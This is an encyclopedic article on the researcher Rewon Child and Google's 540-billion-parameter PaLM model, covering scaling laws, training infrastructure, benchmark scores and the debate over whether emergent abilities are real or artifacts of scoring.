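# Rewon Child and PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model of 2022

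## Rewon Child's work and the record of a part in PaLM

Rewon Child is a machine-learning researcher who worked at OpenAI on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Child later took part in PaLM, the 540-billion-parameter language model that Google announced in April 2022. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Child co-wrote some of the papers behind the idea that such models improve predictably as they grow. Child's role in PaLM is much harder to establish, because the public record of it is only a few lines long.

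### Speech, sparse attention and GPT-2

The earliest papers listed under *Rewon Child* in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, are about speech recognition. One from 2016 is about choosing which recordings are most worth labelling. Three from 2017 are about spotting keywords with small networks, end-to-end recognition, and reducing bias in production systems. The list does not include employers.

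By 2019 Child was at OpenAI and was first author of *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers* (Child, Gray and colleagues, 2019). The Transformer is the network design behind both GPT-3 and PaLM. In its attention step, each position in a sequence draws on every earlier position, so the computation grows with the square of the sequence length, n. The Sparse Transformer splits this step in two, which reduces the growth from n² to n√n.

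In a sequence of 16,384 tokens, whose square root is 128, each position draws only on the 128 or so positions just before it in the first step, and only on every 128th position in the second. Information from any earlier position can still arrive within two steps, but each position needs about 256 connections instead of up to 16,384. This pattern suited images, which have rows of a fixed length, but it could fail on text. For text, Child and colleagues used a pattern in which a few fixed positions in each block collect what came before and pass it on to all later blocks. They trained networks hundreds of layers deep this way and set records on standard tests of text and image modelling.

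GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out the same year. Its paper is missing from the dblp list, but Child's later paper *Very Deep VAEs Generalize Autoregressive Models and Can Outperform Them on Images* (2020) cites it with Child as third of six authors.

### The scaling law of 2020

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters, the amount of training data or the training compute. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a test text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 125 million parameters and 300 billion training tokens,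 took about 2.25 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion. With plentiful data and training run close to the point where the loss stops falling, the results followed a power law:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N}, \qquad \alpha_N \approx 0.076, \qquad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}$$

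Here N is the number of parameters, excluding the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers. The constant N_c depends on how the text is cut into tokens and has no fundamental meaning. The exponent determines how quickly the loss falls as parameters are added. Ten times the parameters multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or 0.84, a drop of about 16 percent. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5 percent. A second fit by Kaplan and colleagues, which also accounted for the number of training steps, gave an exponent of 0.077, which also means a drop of about 16 percent for ten times the parameters.

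The improvement from a tenfold increase in size is larger than it may sound. In the formula, a model with 1.5 billion parameters has a loss of about 2.30, and one with 15 billion has a loss of about 1.93. Because loss is a logarithm, this raises the typical probability on the correct token (the geometric mean) from about 10 percent to about 14 percent. Another tenfold increase, to 150 billion parameters, reduces the 1.93 loss by a further 16 percent.

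Similar laws held for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for efficiently allocated compute, with an exponent of 0.050. These fits led to the practical advice that ten times more compute should be used to train a model about five times larger on only about twice the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this advice with the building of very large models such as GPT-3. It also notes the oddity that the advice favors model size over data, even though data has the larger exponent. The explanation offered is that a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

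Kaplan and colleagues had no theory of why the laws held, and they expected them to fail at some scale. At a large enough scale, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They estimated that this would happen near a trillion parameters, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten in either direction. PaLM, at 540 billion parameters, falls inside that range and is 360 times the size of the largest model in the fit, so the 2020 formula alone could not reliably predict its loss. The formula did not predict scores on particular tasks, and they warned that smooth gains in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

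Child was sixth of the ten authors. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Kaplan and McCandlish led the research, while Child, Tom Brown, Scott Gray and Alec Radford developed the optimized Transformer implementation, which the experiments depended on. The statement does not link Child specifically to the fitted formulas or the advice on allocating compute.

### From GPT-3 to Megatron-Turing NLG

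The division of labour on GPT-3 was similar. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented the model, which had 175 billion parameters and could take on many tasks after seeing a few examples in its input. Child was 15th of 31 authors. According to the contributions list, Child and Mark Chen developed an early version of the project's model-parallel strategy, the method for spreading a network over many chips when it is too big for one, and Child and Gray contributed the sparse transformer. Brown and colleagues credit Kaplan and McCandlish with predicting that a giant model would keep improving, and with applying scaling laws to decide on model size and data.

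*Very Deep VAEs*, a paper on image generation that followed in November 2020, is the only one on the dblp list that Child wrote alone. A variational autoencoder, or VAE, generates an image from layers of hidden variables, whereas an autoregressive model builds it piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. Child argued that VAEs should perform better with more layers. The deeper version beat every autoregressive model of the PixelCNN family on likelihood, and did so more efficiently.

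Child's next large language model was a joint project of Microsoft and NVIDIA. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) lists Child twelfth of twenty authors, with NVIDIA as the employer. The model, MT-NLG for short, had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, and much of the paper describes the engineering needed to train a model that large.

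Memory was the first obstacle. Training takes about 20 bytes per parameter once one counts the weights, the gradients (the corrections computed at each step) and the optimizer's running averages. For 530 billion parameters that comes to more than 10 terabytes, and one of NVIDIA's A100 chips held 80 gigabytes. Smith and colleagues combined three ways of dividing the work:

- Tensor parallelism splits each layer across the eight chips of one server, where connections are fastest.
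- Pipeline parallelism gives successive groups of layers to different servers, 35 in all.
- Data parallelism runs copies of the whole arrangement side by side on different batches of text.

One copy of the model took 8 × 35 = 280 chips. On NVIDIA's Selene supercomputer, the team measured 126 trillion operations per second per chip with 280 servers, about 40 percent of the chip's peak, and 113 trillion with 420 servers. Adding servers shortened each training step but left more of each chip's capacity unused. Child had worked on the same kind of problem for GPT-3, but there is no record of which part of the MT-NLG work was Child's.

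### The evidence on PaLM

Google announced PaLM on April 4, 2022, in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*. In the acknowledgements, Narang and Chowdhery (2022) thank "the entire PaLM team" and name 60 people, with Child 51st. Child is also certainly an author of the PaLM paper, listed 53rd of 67 on dblp. The author list follows the same order as the acknowledgements, with Chowdhery and Narang first and the five people the announcement calls advisors last. Child's low position is only weak evidence of a smaller share of the work, since the announcement does not explain the order.

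The other evidence is a sentence on Child's own web page. After describing the OpenAI papers, Child mentions work on "reducing the limitations of those techniques (very deep VAEs)" and says that Child "collaborated to apply them on larger supercomputers (MT-NLG and PaLM)". Here "them" refers not to very deep VAEs but to the subjects of the previous sentence, which are the Sparse Transformer and the large models GPT-2, GPT-3 and Image GPT (a model that predicts pixels as GPT-2 predicts words). The natural reading is that Child helped to train large Transformer language models on bigger machines than before. The sentence is not good evidence that PaLM used Child's sparse attention. Narang and Chowdhery describe PaLM as following a well-established recipe and do not mention sparse attention.

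That would fit Child's earlier work on fast Transformer code and model parallelism, but neither page describes what Child did on PaLM or gives a job title or dates of employment. Child's page also does not list Google as an employer.

Press reports identify Child's former employer as Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. A CNBC report that NBC Connecticut republished calls Child and Maarten Bosma, another PaLM author, "two former Google Brain researchers" and adds that, according to LinkedIn, both joined the start-up Inflection AI in April. A copy in the Mammoth Times, *The co-founders of DeepMind and LinkedIn have raised $225 million* (2022), is dated May 16, 2022. A day later, The Decoder (2022) also described Child as "formerly of Google Brain". This second report adds little weight because it covers the same funding round and names the same recruits, so it may well be based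 on the first. Still, people normally write their own LinkedIn profiles, and there is no reason to doubt this one.

Going by these dates, Child left Google around the month PaLM came out, probably after a short stay. The start date is undocumented. The MT-NLG paper still listed Child at NVIDIA in January 2022, but papers often give the employer at the time of the work, so Child may have moved to Google some months earlier.

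### Stated views

Child has said very little on record about the purpose of this work. Child's web page opens with the aim of making machines more helpful "through unsupervised learning that scales". Unsupervised learning means learning from unlabelled data, as a language model does when it predicts the next token. Child also describes the OpenAI papers as showing "the emergent capabilities of large language models". Child does not define "emergent" on the page, and researchers later argued at length over the word. The phrase does not show whether Child thinks such capabilities arrive suddenly.

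Child appears to have given no interviews and made no public statement on AI risk or governance. The papers are weak evidence of Child's views. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* discusses misuse, bias and energy use, but Brown and colleagues credit the threat analysis to Ariel Herbert-Voss, the fairness analysis to Sandhini Agarwal and the lead on ethical impacts to Jack Clark. Child is not among the ten people they name as writers of the text.

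### Inflection AI and Microsoft

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, started Inflection in early 2022 with Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and the former DeepMind researcher Karén Simonyan to let people talk to computers in ordinary language. Child's page lists a place "on the founding team". When Inflection released its first language model in 2023, The Decoder reported that it was said to be on a par with GPT-3.5, PaLM 540B and DeepMind's Chinchilla.

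In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and part of Inflection's staff. Fortune (2024) noted that Microsoft called the deal an "organizational update" and mentioned only "several members" of the team. According to the web page, Microsoft hired the group, including Child, to form a new division, Microsoft AI.

For the division's first year and a half, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI capped the size of the models Microsoft could train, measured in computing operations. Fortune (2025) reported the cap when Suleyman announced a new superintelligence team in November 2025 and the restriction ended. It is not publicly known whether Child joined that team. The web page is undated and gives no job title at Microsoft, and there seems to be no later account of Child's work.

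## How the 540B model was trained and what it scored

This section is based on Google's announcement of April 4, 2022, and on other studies, most of them also from Google. In the announcement, Narang and Chowdhery call PaLM a dense, decoder-only Transformer. A dense model uses every parameter on every token, whereas a sparse one routes each token through only some of them. This kind of sparsity is unrelated to Child's sparse attention. A decoder-only model has one stack of layers that processes text from left to right and predicts the next token. The original Transformer also had an encoder, a second stack that processed the whole input first. GPT-3 was also a dense, decoder-only model, so PaLM was new mostly in its size and in the systems needed to train it.

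### One model on two pods

Google trained PaLM on its own TPU v4 chips. Each has 32 gigabytes of memory, according to *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022), a study of how to run PaLM after training. Like MT-NLG, PaLM was far too big to fit in one chip's memory.

The run used 6,144 chips in two pods, each a supercomputer of up to 4,096 chips with its own fast network. An even split would put 3,072 chips in each pod, which fits the slices of about 3,000 chips that *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes for large language models. Leaving a quarter of a pod free is useful because a training job on this scale needs all its chips to work, and the pod's optical switches can bring in a spare block of 64 chips when one fails.

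Narang and Chowdhery outline how Google divided the work: data parallelism between the pods, and both data and model parallelism within each. Google's Pathways software made the link between pods possible. Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues (2022), in *Pathways*, explain the mechanism. When they trained smaller models on two groups of chips, each training step went as follows:

1. Each group holds a full copy of the model and receives its own share of the text.
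2. Within a group, the chips divide the work further, by model parallelism (another name for tensor parallelism) and by data parallelism.
3. Each group computes its gradients and combines them over its fast internal links.
4. The groups send each other their gradients over the data center's slower general network.
5. Each group applies the gradients it has received and starts the next step. Both copies make the same update, so they stay identical.

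Two groups linked in this way trained models of 64 and 136 billion parameters at about 97 percent of the speed of a single group with the same total number of chips, even though the larger model's groups had to exchange 1,030 gigabytes of data to combine their gradients. PaLM was four times the size of the larger model, so the 97 percent figure is only a rough guide to its training speed. Before Pathways, programs written in JAX, Google's library for this kind of computing, could not train across pods because their chips could exchange data only over a pod's internal links.

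MT-NLG had used pipeline parallelism to spread its training across many servers. A pipeline leaves some chips idle while its stages fill and empty, and Narang and Chowdhery present PaLM's arrangement as an alternative. But when Barham and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 128 TPU cores, a four-stage pipeline was faster, processing 133,700 tokens a second against 125,700 for model parallelism.

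In tests, the same models gave identical numerical results on Pathways and on the older software. Pathways therefore affected how large a model Google could train in a reasonable time, but did not in itself make the model better at any task.

### How much of the hardware the training used

Narang and Chowdhery report a hardware FLOPs utilization of 57.8 percent, the highest at the time for a language model of this scale. This means the chips performed 57.8 percent of the arithmetic per second that they could in theory. Jouppi and colleagues add that PaLM sustained this rate for 50 days.

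Some of that arithmetic was repeated. To save memory, a training program can discard intermediate results from the forward pass through the network and recompute them during the backward pass. Hardware utilization includes this repeated work. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) defines both that measure and model FLOPs utilization, which is a better guide to training speed because it counts only the operations the model itself requires.

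Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A program that repeats the whole forward pass does about eight, so only three quarters of its arithmetic is strictly needed. On that basis, MT-NLG's 40 percent of peak becomes 30 percent, the figure in Google's undated comparison, *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4*. The comparison also lists GPT-3 at 21 percent, Gopher (a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind) at 32 percent and PaLM at 46 percent. PaLM's figure is 57.8 percent when repeated work is included, which suggests that its chips did about a quarter more arithmetic than the model strictly needed.

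Part of PaLM's advantage came from a change to the Transformer's layers. Each block of a Transformer has an attention step and a feedforward step, which processes each position separately. Normally the second waits for the first:

$$h = x + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}_1(x)), \qquad y = h + \text{FF}(\text{LN}_2(h))$$

Here x is the block's input, y is its output, and LN is a rescaling that keeps the numbers in a stable range. PaLM computes both steps from the same input and adds the results:

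$$y = x + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}(x)) + \text{FF}(\text{LN}(x))$$

According to Pope and colleagues, this is faster because the chips can merge several matrix multiplications into fewer, larger ones, which run more efficiently, and because they have to pool their partial results once per block instead of twice. However, the feedforward step can no longer use the output of the attention step in the same block.

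It is uncertain how much time the parallel layers saved in PaLM's training. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) cites a 15 percent gain in training speed from the same change in an earlier program, with similar loss early in training. Pope and colleagues built a version of PaLM 540B with the usual order and found that each step of generating text took 14 percent longer, but generation uses the chips differently from training. The hardware also contributed to PaLM's efficiency. Google measured 44 to 56 percent model utilization on TPU v4 chips with ordinary GPT-style models, but warns that PaLM's figure is not directly comparable with these because of its parallel layers. Those benchmark runs used synthetic text and at most 2,048 chips.

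Model utilization is still a standard measure, though a higher percentage does not mean a faster chip. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent for steady pretraining on NVIDIA's B300, which has a peak of 2,250 trillion operations a second, compared with 275 trillion for a TPU v4. Each B300 therefore performs about 470 trillion useful operations a second, nearly four times the 127 trillion per chip for PaLM.

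### The training text

The training data consisted of web documents, books, Wikipedia, conversations and code from GitHub. About 22 percent of it was not in English, and 5 percent was code.

The vocabulary, which determines how text is split into tokens, had three unusual features. It kept all spaces and line breaks, which carry meaning in code. It split unfamiliar characters into bytes, so it could represent any text. It also gave every digit its own token, so 1,234 always contains the same four digit tokens, whereas other vocabularies may split numbers into irregular chunks. Narang and Chowdhery suspect that the separate digits helped with arithmetic. This is plausible, but testing it would require a second model that differed only in its vocabulary.

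PaLM did well on code, although code made up only a small share of its training data. Its few-shot results matched those of a fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter version of Codex, OpenAI's programming model, which had trained on 50 times as much Python. Narang and Chowdhery take this as a sign that larger models learn more from each example. PaLM was also 45 times as large as that version of Codex, so although it used less Python, it did not use less computing.

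### English tasks

In April 2022, PaLM's scores on many tests were the best that a general language model had achieved. Most came from few-shot prompting, in which the tester gives the model a few solved examples followed by a new problem, and the model continues the text with an answer. This does not change the model's parameters, whereas fine-tuning adjusts them through further training on examples of the task.

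Google tested PaLM on 29 widely used English tasks, including question answering, sentence completion, reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning. On 28 of them, it beat the few-shot results of earlier large models such as GPT-3, MT-NLG, Gopher and DeepMind's Chinchilla.

It is much harder to say what caused it. The rivals had different training text, vocabularies and designs as well as different sizes, and a win over any one of them does not isolate the effect of scale. MT-NLG is the clearest case. It was almost as large as PaLM, so size can hardly explain why PaLM did better. (Whether PaLM had too many parameters for the amount of text it read is a separate dispute.)

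### Grade-school mathematics

PaLM's best-known result is on GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic to solve. About 7,500 are for training and 1,000 for testing.

PaLM's score depended on chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples in the input show the intermediate steps as well as the answer. The model then tends to write out its own steps. One problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces a person can cut from 4 feet of wire. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The 540B model first converted 4 feet to 48 inches, then divided by 6 and correctly answered 8.

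In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote eight such examples by hand and tested three sizes of PaLM with and without the steps. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in GSM8K and in MAWPS, an older and easier collection.

| PaLM version | GSM8K, answer only | GSM8K, chain of thought | MAWPS, answer only | MAWPS, chain of thought |
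|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 | 61.8 | 80.3 |
| 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 | 79.2 | 93.3 |

The steps helped most on problems that needed several of them. On the one-step problems in MAWPS, the 540B model scored 94.1 percent with or without the steps. On a multi-step group, its score rose from 42.2 to 94.7 percent with them.

Wei and colleagues also tested why the method works. They prompted PaLM and LaMDA, an earlier Google model, to write only an equation before the answer, to write a row of dots, or to give the reasoning after the answer. None of these helped much on GSM8K, where the models had to write the steps in words before the answer to get the full benefit. The dots gave the models extra tokens to compute with, so extra computation alone does not seem to account for the gain.

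Google announced that PaLM scored 58 percent on GSM8K, against 55 percent for the previous best system, which Cobbe and colleagues had built from GPT-3. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 7,500 training problems and used it to generate 100 solutions to each. They marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer and trained a second network, the verifier, to predict which were right. The system, which also had a calculator, generated 100 solutions to each test problem and submitted the one the verifier rated highest.

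PaLM probably also had a calculator when it scored 58 percent, since Wei and colleagues report 56.9 percent without one and 58.6 with one. Its lead is small either way. With 1,000 problems, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a gap of two or three points is too small to show which system was better. It is more important that PaLM matched the other system after seeing eight examples, with no fine-tuning and only one attempt at each problem.

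A later version of Codex outscored PaLM in the study, solving 63.1 percent of the problems with the same prompts and no calculator. Narang and Chowdhery note that PaLM's score came close to the 60 percent average of children aged 9 to 12, but Cobbe and colleagues write that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem.

Comparing the three sizes of PaLM is a fairer test of scale than comparing PaLM with any rival, because the three belong to one family of models. But Wei and colleagues caution that model size often goes together with other factors, such as training compute. In the table, the models with more parameters and more training compute scored higher, though how much higher depended on the prompt. Going from 8 to 540 billion parameters added 13 points on GSM8K when PaLM gave only answers, and 53 points when it wrote out its steps.

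### The BIG-bench average

BIG-bench is a collection of more than 150 language-model tests by many contributors. Google compared PaLM with Gopher and Chinchilla on the 58 tasks for which it had results from all three. PaLM's average score rose log-linearly with scale, meaning that it gained about the same number of points each time the model's size was multiplied by the same factor. Going from 8 to 62 billion parameters multiplies the size by 7.8, and going from 62 to 540 billion multiplies it by 8.7, so the two steps should bring similar gains.

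Narang and Chowdhery infer that the benefits of scale had not yet leveled off. That is a fair reading of the range they tested, but three model sizes give little basis for projecting a trend, and a score with a maximum cannot rise linearly forever. The average can also rise steadily while scores on individual tasks jump or stay flat.

With five examples in its input, PaLM 540B also beat the average score of people who attempted the same 58 tasks. It may not have matched the best of them, or beaten the average on every task, since a large lead on some tasks can make up for failures on others.

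### Gains without more parameters

Jeff Dean, then a senior research leader at Google, saw PaLM as further evidence that increasing parameters and training data together improves a model's abilities. Dean (2023), in *Google Research, 2022 & beyond*, also describes Minerva, which Google made by training PaLM further on mathematical and scientific documents. Minerva combined chain-of-thought prompting with self-consistency, which samples many solutions and takes the most common answer. It solved 78.5 percent of GSM8K with the same 540 billion parameters, which shows how much PaLM could improve without getting larger.

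In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated roughly from the scores of fine-tuned GPT-3 models that gave one answer per problem. They estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to score 80 percent, more than 18,000 times as many as PaLM has.

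## The sudden gains on some tasks and the dispute over them

PaLM's average score over 58 BIG-bench tasks rose steadily with model size, but on some individual tasks the versions with 8 and 62 billion parameters did little better than guessing, while the 540B version did far better. A rise much steeper than the smaller models' results would suggest is called a discontinuous gain. Researchers have argued since 2022 over whether these gains are abrupt changes in what a model can do or a side effect of the scoring method.

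### Which tasks jumped

For a later Google study, *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022) selected 21 BIG-bench tasks, looking for ones where PaLM's performance stays roughly flat from 8B to 62B parameters but "suddenly unlocks at 540B". The largest model scored 97.7 percent on a common-sense test called crass_ai and 91.2 percent on matching English proverbs. But it still did poorly on some of the selected tasks. On navigate, which tests whether a series of steps and turns leads back to the starting point, PaLM 540B scored 55.3 percent, when guessing yes or no would give about 50, so not all 21 tasks show a real jump.

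Jumps like these can coexist with a smooth average if they happen at different model sizes. For example, 30 tasks might each have a score of zero until it jumps to 60. If ten jump at 8B, ten more at 62B and the last ten at 540B, the average rises in equal steps from 20 to 40 to 60, although no single task improved gradually.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues sorted all 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. Performance improved smoothly with model size on 58 tasks. It first rose well above chance with GPT-3 or LaMDA on 25 tasks, and only with some version of PaLM on another 42. No model beat chance on 45 tasks, and the remaining 40 fitted none of these groups, often because the scores were noisy or did not track model size. Two of the researchers had to agree on every task labelled emergent, but the team acknowledged that "near-random" is a matter of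 judgment.

PaLM's sudden gains at 540B were in different skills from those Google advertised in April 2022. Narang and Chowdhery said PaLM could, for example, distinguish cause from effect, understand combinations of concepts and guess a film from emoji. Wei and colleagues list cause and effect among the tasks that improved smoothly with scale, and PaLM 62B was already above chance on the other two.

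### What "emergent" means

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. As scale increases, scores stay near chance up to some threshold and then rise well above chance. They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models. They measure scale mainly by training compute, since models with more parameters are usually trained with more compute.

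"Emergent" also has an older, broader meaning that doesn't involve suddenness. According to an explainer from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, everything a neural network learns is emergent in this sense, because engineers design only the network's simple structure and its training procedure.

One of the most striking sudden gains was PaLM's on Word in Context, a test in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether a word they share has the same meaning in both. With one example in the input, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models, trained with roughly 3 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²³ FLOPs, did no better than chance. The GPT-3 team suspected that the model's left-to-right design was the cause and suggested training a model of similar size that could read in both directions. PaLM 540B kept the left-to-right design but rose above chance with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, so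 GPT-3's failure was not proof that scale could not help.

### Thresholds that moved

PaLM 62B beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not, so size alone did not set the threshold. PaLM 62B also used slightly less training compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training text, with more code and more languages than LaMDA's, may explain the result, along with design differences such as splitting numbers into digits. Nobody has tested these explanations separately, because each test would require training another large model.

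Tay and colleagues came closer to a controlled experiment. They took finished PaLM models and trained them a little further on the same data with a different objective. The models had to fill in missing stretches of text as well as predict the next token, and they could read the opening part of each passage in both directions. The extra training added about 0.16 percent to the 540B model's compute. The resulting models, called U-PaLM, began to improve at 62B on several tasks where PaLM had improved only at 540B, among them crass_ai and a fact-checking test. U-PaLM 8B beat PaLM 540B on navigate and on a test of naming a shape from its drawing commands.

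This is stronger evidence than the comparison with GPT-3 because the two sets of models share their data and nearly all their training. At least for these tasks, the threshold depended on the training method as much as on the number of parameters. The GPT-3 team had proposed roughly the same remedy, reading in both directions, for Word in Context, and here it improved results on other tasks with little extra training.

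### The gap between 62B and 540B

PaLM came in only three sizes. PaLM 540B used 2.53 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, almost nine times as many as the next largest, PaLM 62B, which used 2.9 × 10²³. If a task score is 25 percent at 62B and 90 percent at 540B, it may have jumped at some point in between, or it may have climbed by about 20 points with each doubling of size. Both curves fit equally well because there is no model between those sizes. Either would surprise someone who had seen only the flat scores at 8B and 62B, but a steady climb would give some warning to a laboratory that trained models of intermediate size.

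Partly trained models could fill some of the gap, since a 540B model halfway through training has used half the compute. Tay and colleagues worked with three partly trained snapshots of PaLM 540B, but they report the snapshots' results on 26 standard language tasks, not on the BIG-bench tasks where scores jumped.

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) uses snapshots in this way for other models, including ones with 30 and 175 billion parameters. It compares BIG-bench scores with validation perplexity, another way of expressing loss (a perplexity of 8 is a loss of about 2.08). On six tasks chosen for their sudden scaling, accuracy rose sharply once perplexity fell below 8, while on 12 tasks chosen for steady scaling it rose gradually. So some tasks still show a steep climb even when measured at many points. But perplexity falls more slowly as training goes on, so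 a climb that is steep against perplexity may be gentler against compute.

### The objection that scoring creates the jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford University argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Their argument starts from the scaling laws, under which loss falls smoothly as models grow. If ℓ(N) is the loss per token of a model with N parameters, the chance of getting one token right is roughly

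$$p(N) = e^{-\ell(N)}$$

Now suppose the test gives credit only when all k tokens of an answer are correct. If errors on different tokens are independent, the expected score is

$$\text{score}(N) \approx p(N)^k = e^{-k\,\ell(N)}$$

For a ten-token answer, the numbers work out as follows.

| Accuracy on each token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
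| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 97% | 0.3 | 74% |

The first gain of ten percentage points in per-token accuracy raises the all-or-nothing score by only eight points, while the last gain, of seven points, raises it by 39. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily throughout, without any sudden change inside the model.

Small tests make the effect look sharper. A model that gets half its tokens right will get about one in a thousand ten-token answers entirely right. On a test of 100 questions it will usually score zero, as if it had no ability at all.

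If a model raises the probability of the right answer from 45 to 55 percent on a two-option multiple-choice question, its mark goes from zero to full. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared distance between that probability and 1, improves only from 0.30 to 0.20. When many such questions are close to 50 percent, a small change in the probabilities can change the overall test score substantially.

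Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models of different sizes, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Accuracy appeared to jump when answers were four or five digits long, but when they scored the same outputs by the number of tokens that needed correcting, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they found that even the small models were above chance in accuracy. For LaMDA, they replaced multiple-choice marks with Brier scores, and the jumps they examined disappeared.

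They also found that more than 92 percent of the BIG-bench cases Wei had labelled emergent appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. That fits the argument, but both are obvious ways to mark a test, so the figure would mean more alongside the share of all BIG-bench tasks that use them.

An older GPT-3 result shows how much of a sudden gain the scoring can explain. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites results from Ganguli and colleagues on adding three-digit numbers. The model with 6 billion parameters got 1 percent of answers correct, the one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 percent. If each answer has three digits and the errors are independent, these scores correspond to about 22, 43 and 93 percent of digits correct. That is a gain of about 19 points per doubling of size between the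 first two models and about 13 between the last two. Both assumptions are crude, but they suggest that digit accuracy improved, if anything, more slowly over the range where the score jumped from 8 to 80 percent.

### Replies to the objection

Before Schaeffer and colleagues wrote their paper, Wei and colleagues had already accepted that scoring by exact match could hide gradual progress. But they called this "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also occur on classification tasks such as Word in Context, where a one-word answer has no chain of tokens in which errors can multiply. Their argument is good against the ten-token example but weaker against the point about multiple choice, because classification also turns a probability into a right or wrong mark.

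Their own measurements partly support the other side. On six tasks where LaMDA's score jumped, the loss was already improving in small models that still scored near chance, so those models were learning something the scores did not measure. But on the three tasks that required a written answer, the loss curve also bent where the score rose sharply, so the change was not confined to the metric.

As LaMDA grew, its loss on the three classification tasks fell for the wrong options as well as the right one. Its score rose only at the size where the two losses began to separate. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* describes the same separation on its six tasks with sudden gains. This suggests that a model can get better at predicting the text of a test for a long time without getting better at choosing the answer, so a smoothly falling loss in that period does not show that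 the ability is growing.

Berti and colleagues object to the replacement metrics. If a model gives 2724 as the sum of 4237 and 5487, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. Counting wrong digits makes progress look smooth, but the answer is useless to someone who needs the sum. They add that a logarithmic axis makes the GPT-3 accuracy curves look flatter, although accuracy still rises from below 10 percent to nearly 100. They also point out that one of the three LaMDA tasks had not shown a jump under the original metric either.

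Schaeffer and colleagues say that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, a narrower claim than their title may suggest, and that their results do not rule out real ones. They could not test PaLM because outsiders had no access to the model or its outputs. The metric may well explain part of PaLM's steep gains, but nobody has shown how much.

### Chance in training

Some later experiments found jumps even on measures that give partial credit. Berti and colleagues describe two in their survey. Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, performance stayed near chance until the training loss fell below a certain value, and then rose. The rise remained when they used Brier scores, which give partial credit. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed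 invented biographies into ordinary web text. Their models learned almost none of the facts until the models reached a certain size or the biographies made up enough of the mixture, and the change was abrupt even when measured by loss.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that fits neither side of the dispute. They trained small Transformers hundreds of times from different random seeds, the numbers that fix a network's starting parameters and the order of its data. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded. The probability of landing in the successful cluster rose gradually with network size. Most scaling studies train only one model at each size, so they could show a sudden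 leap where one run failed and the next larger one succeeded.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer, so they did not come from the scoring. There was also a real minimum size, since no network with fewer than three layers succeeded. But this minimum was smaller than the size at which most runs succeeded, so researchers testing a single series of models could easily overestimate it.

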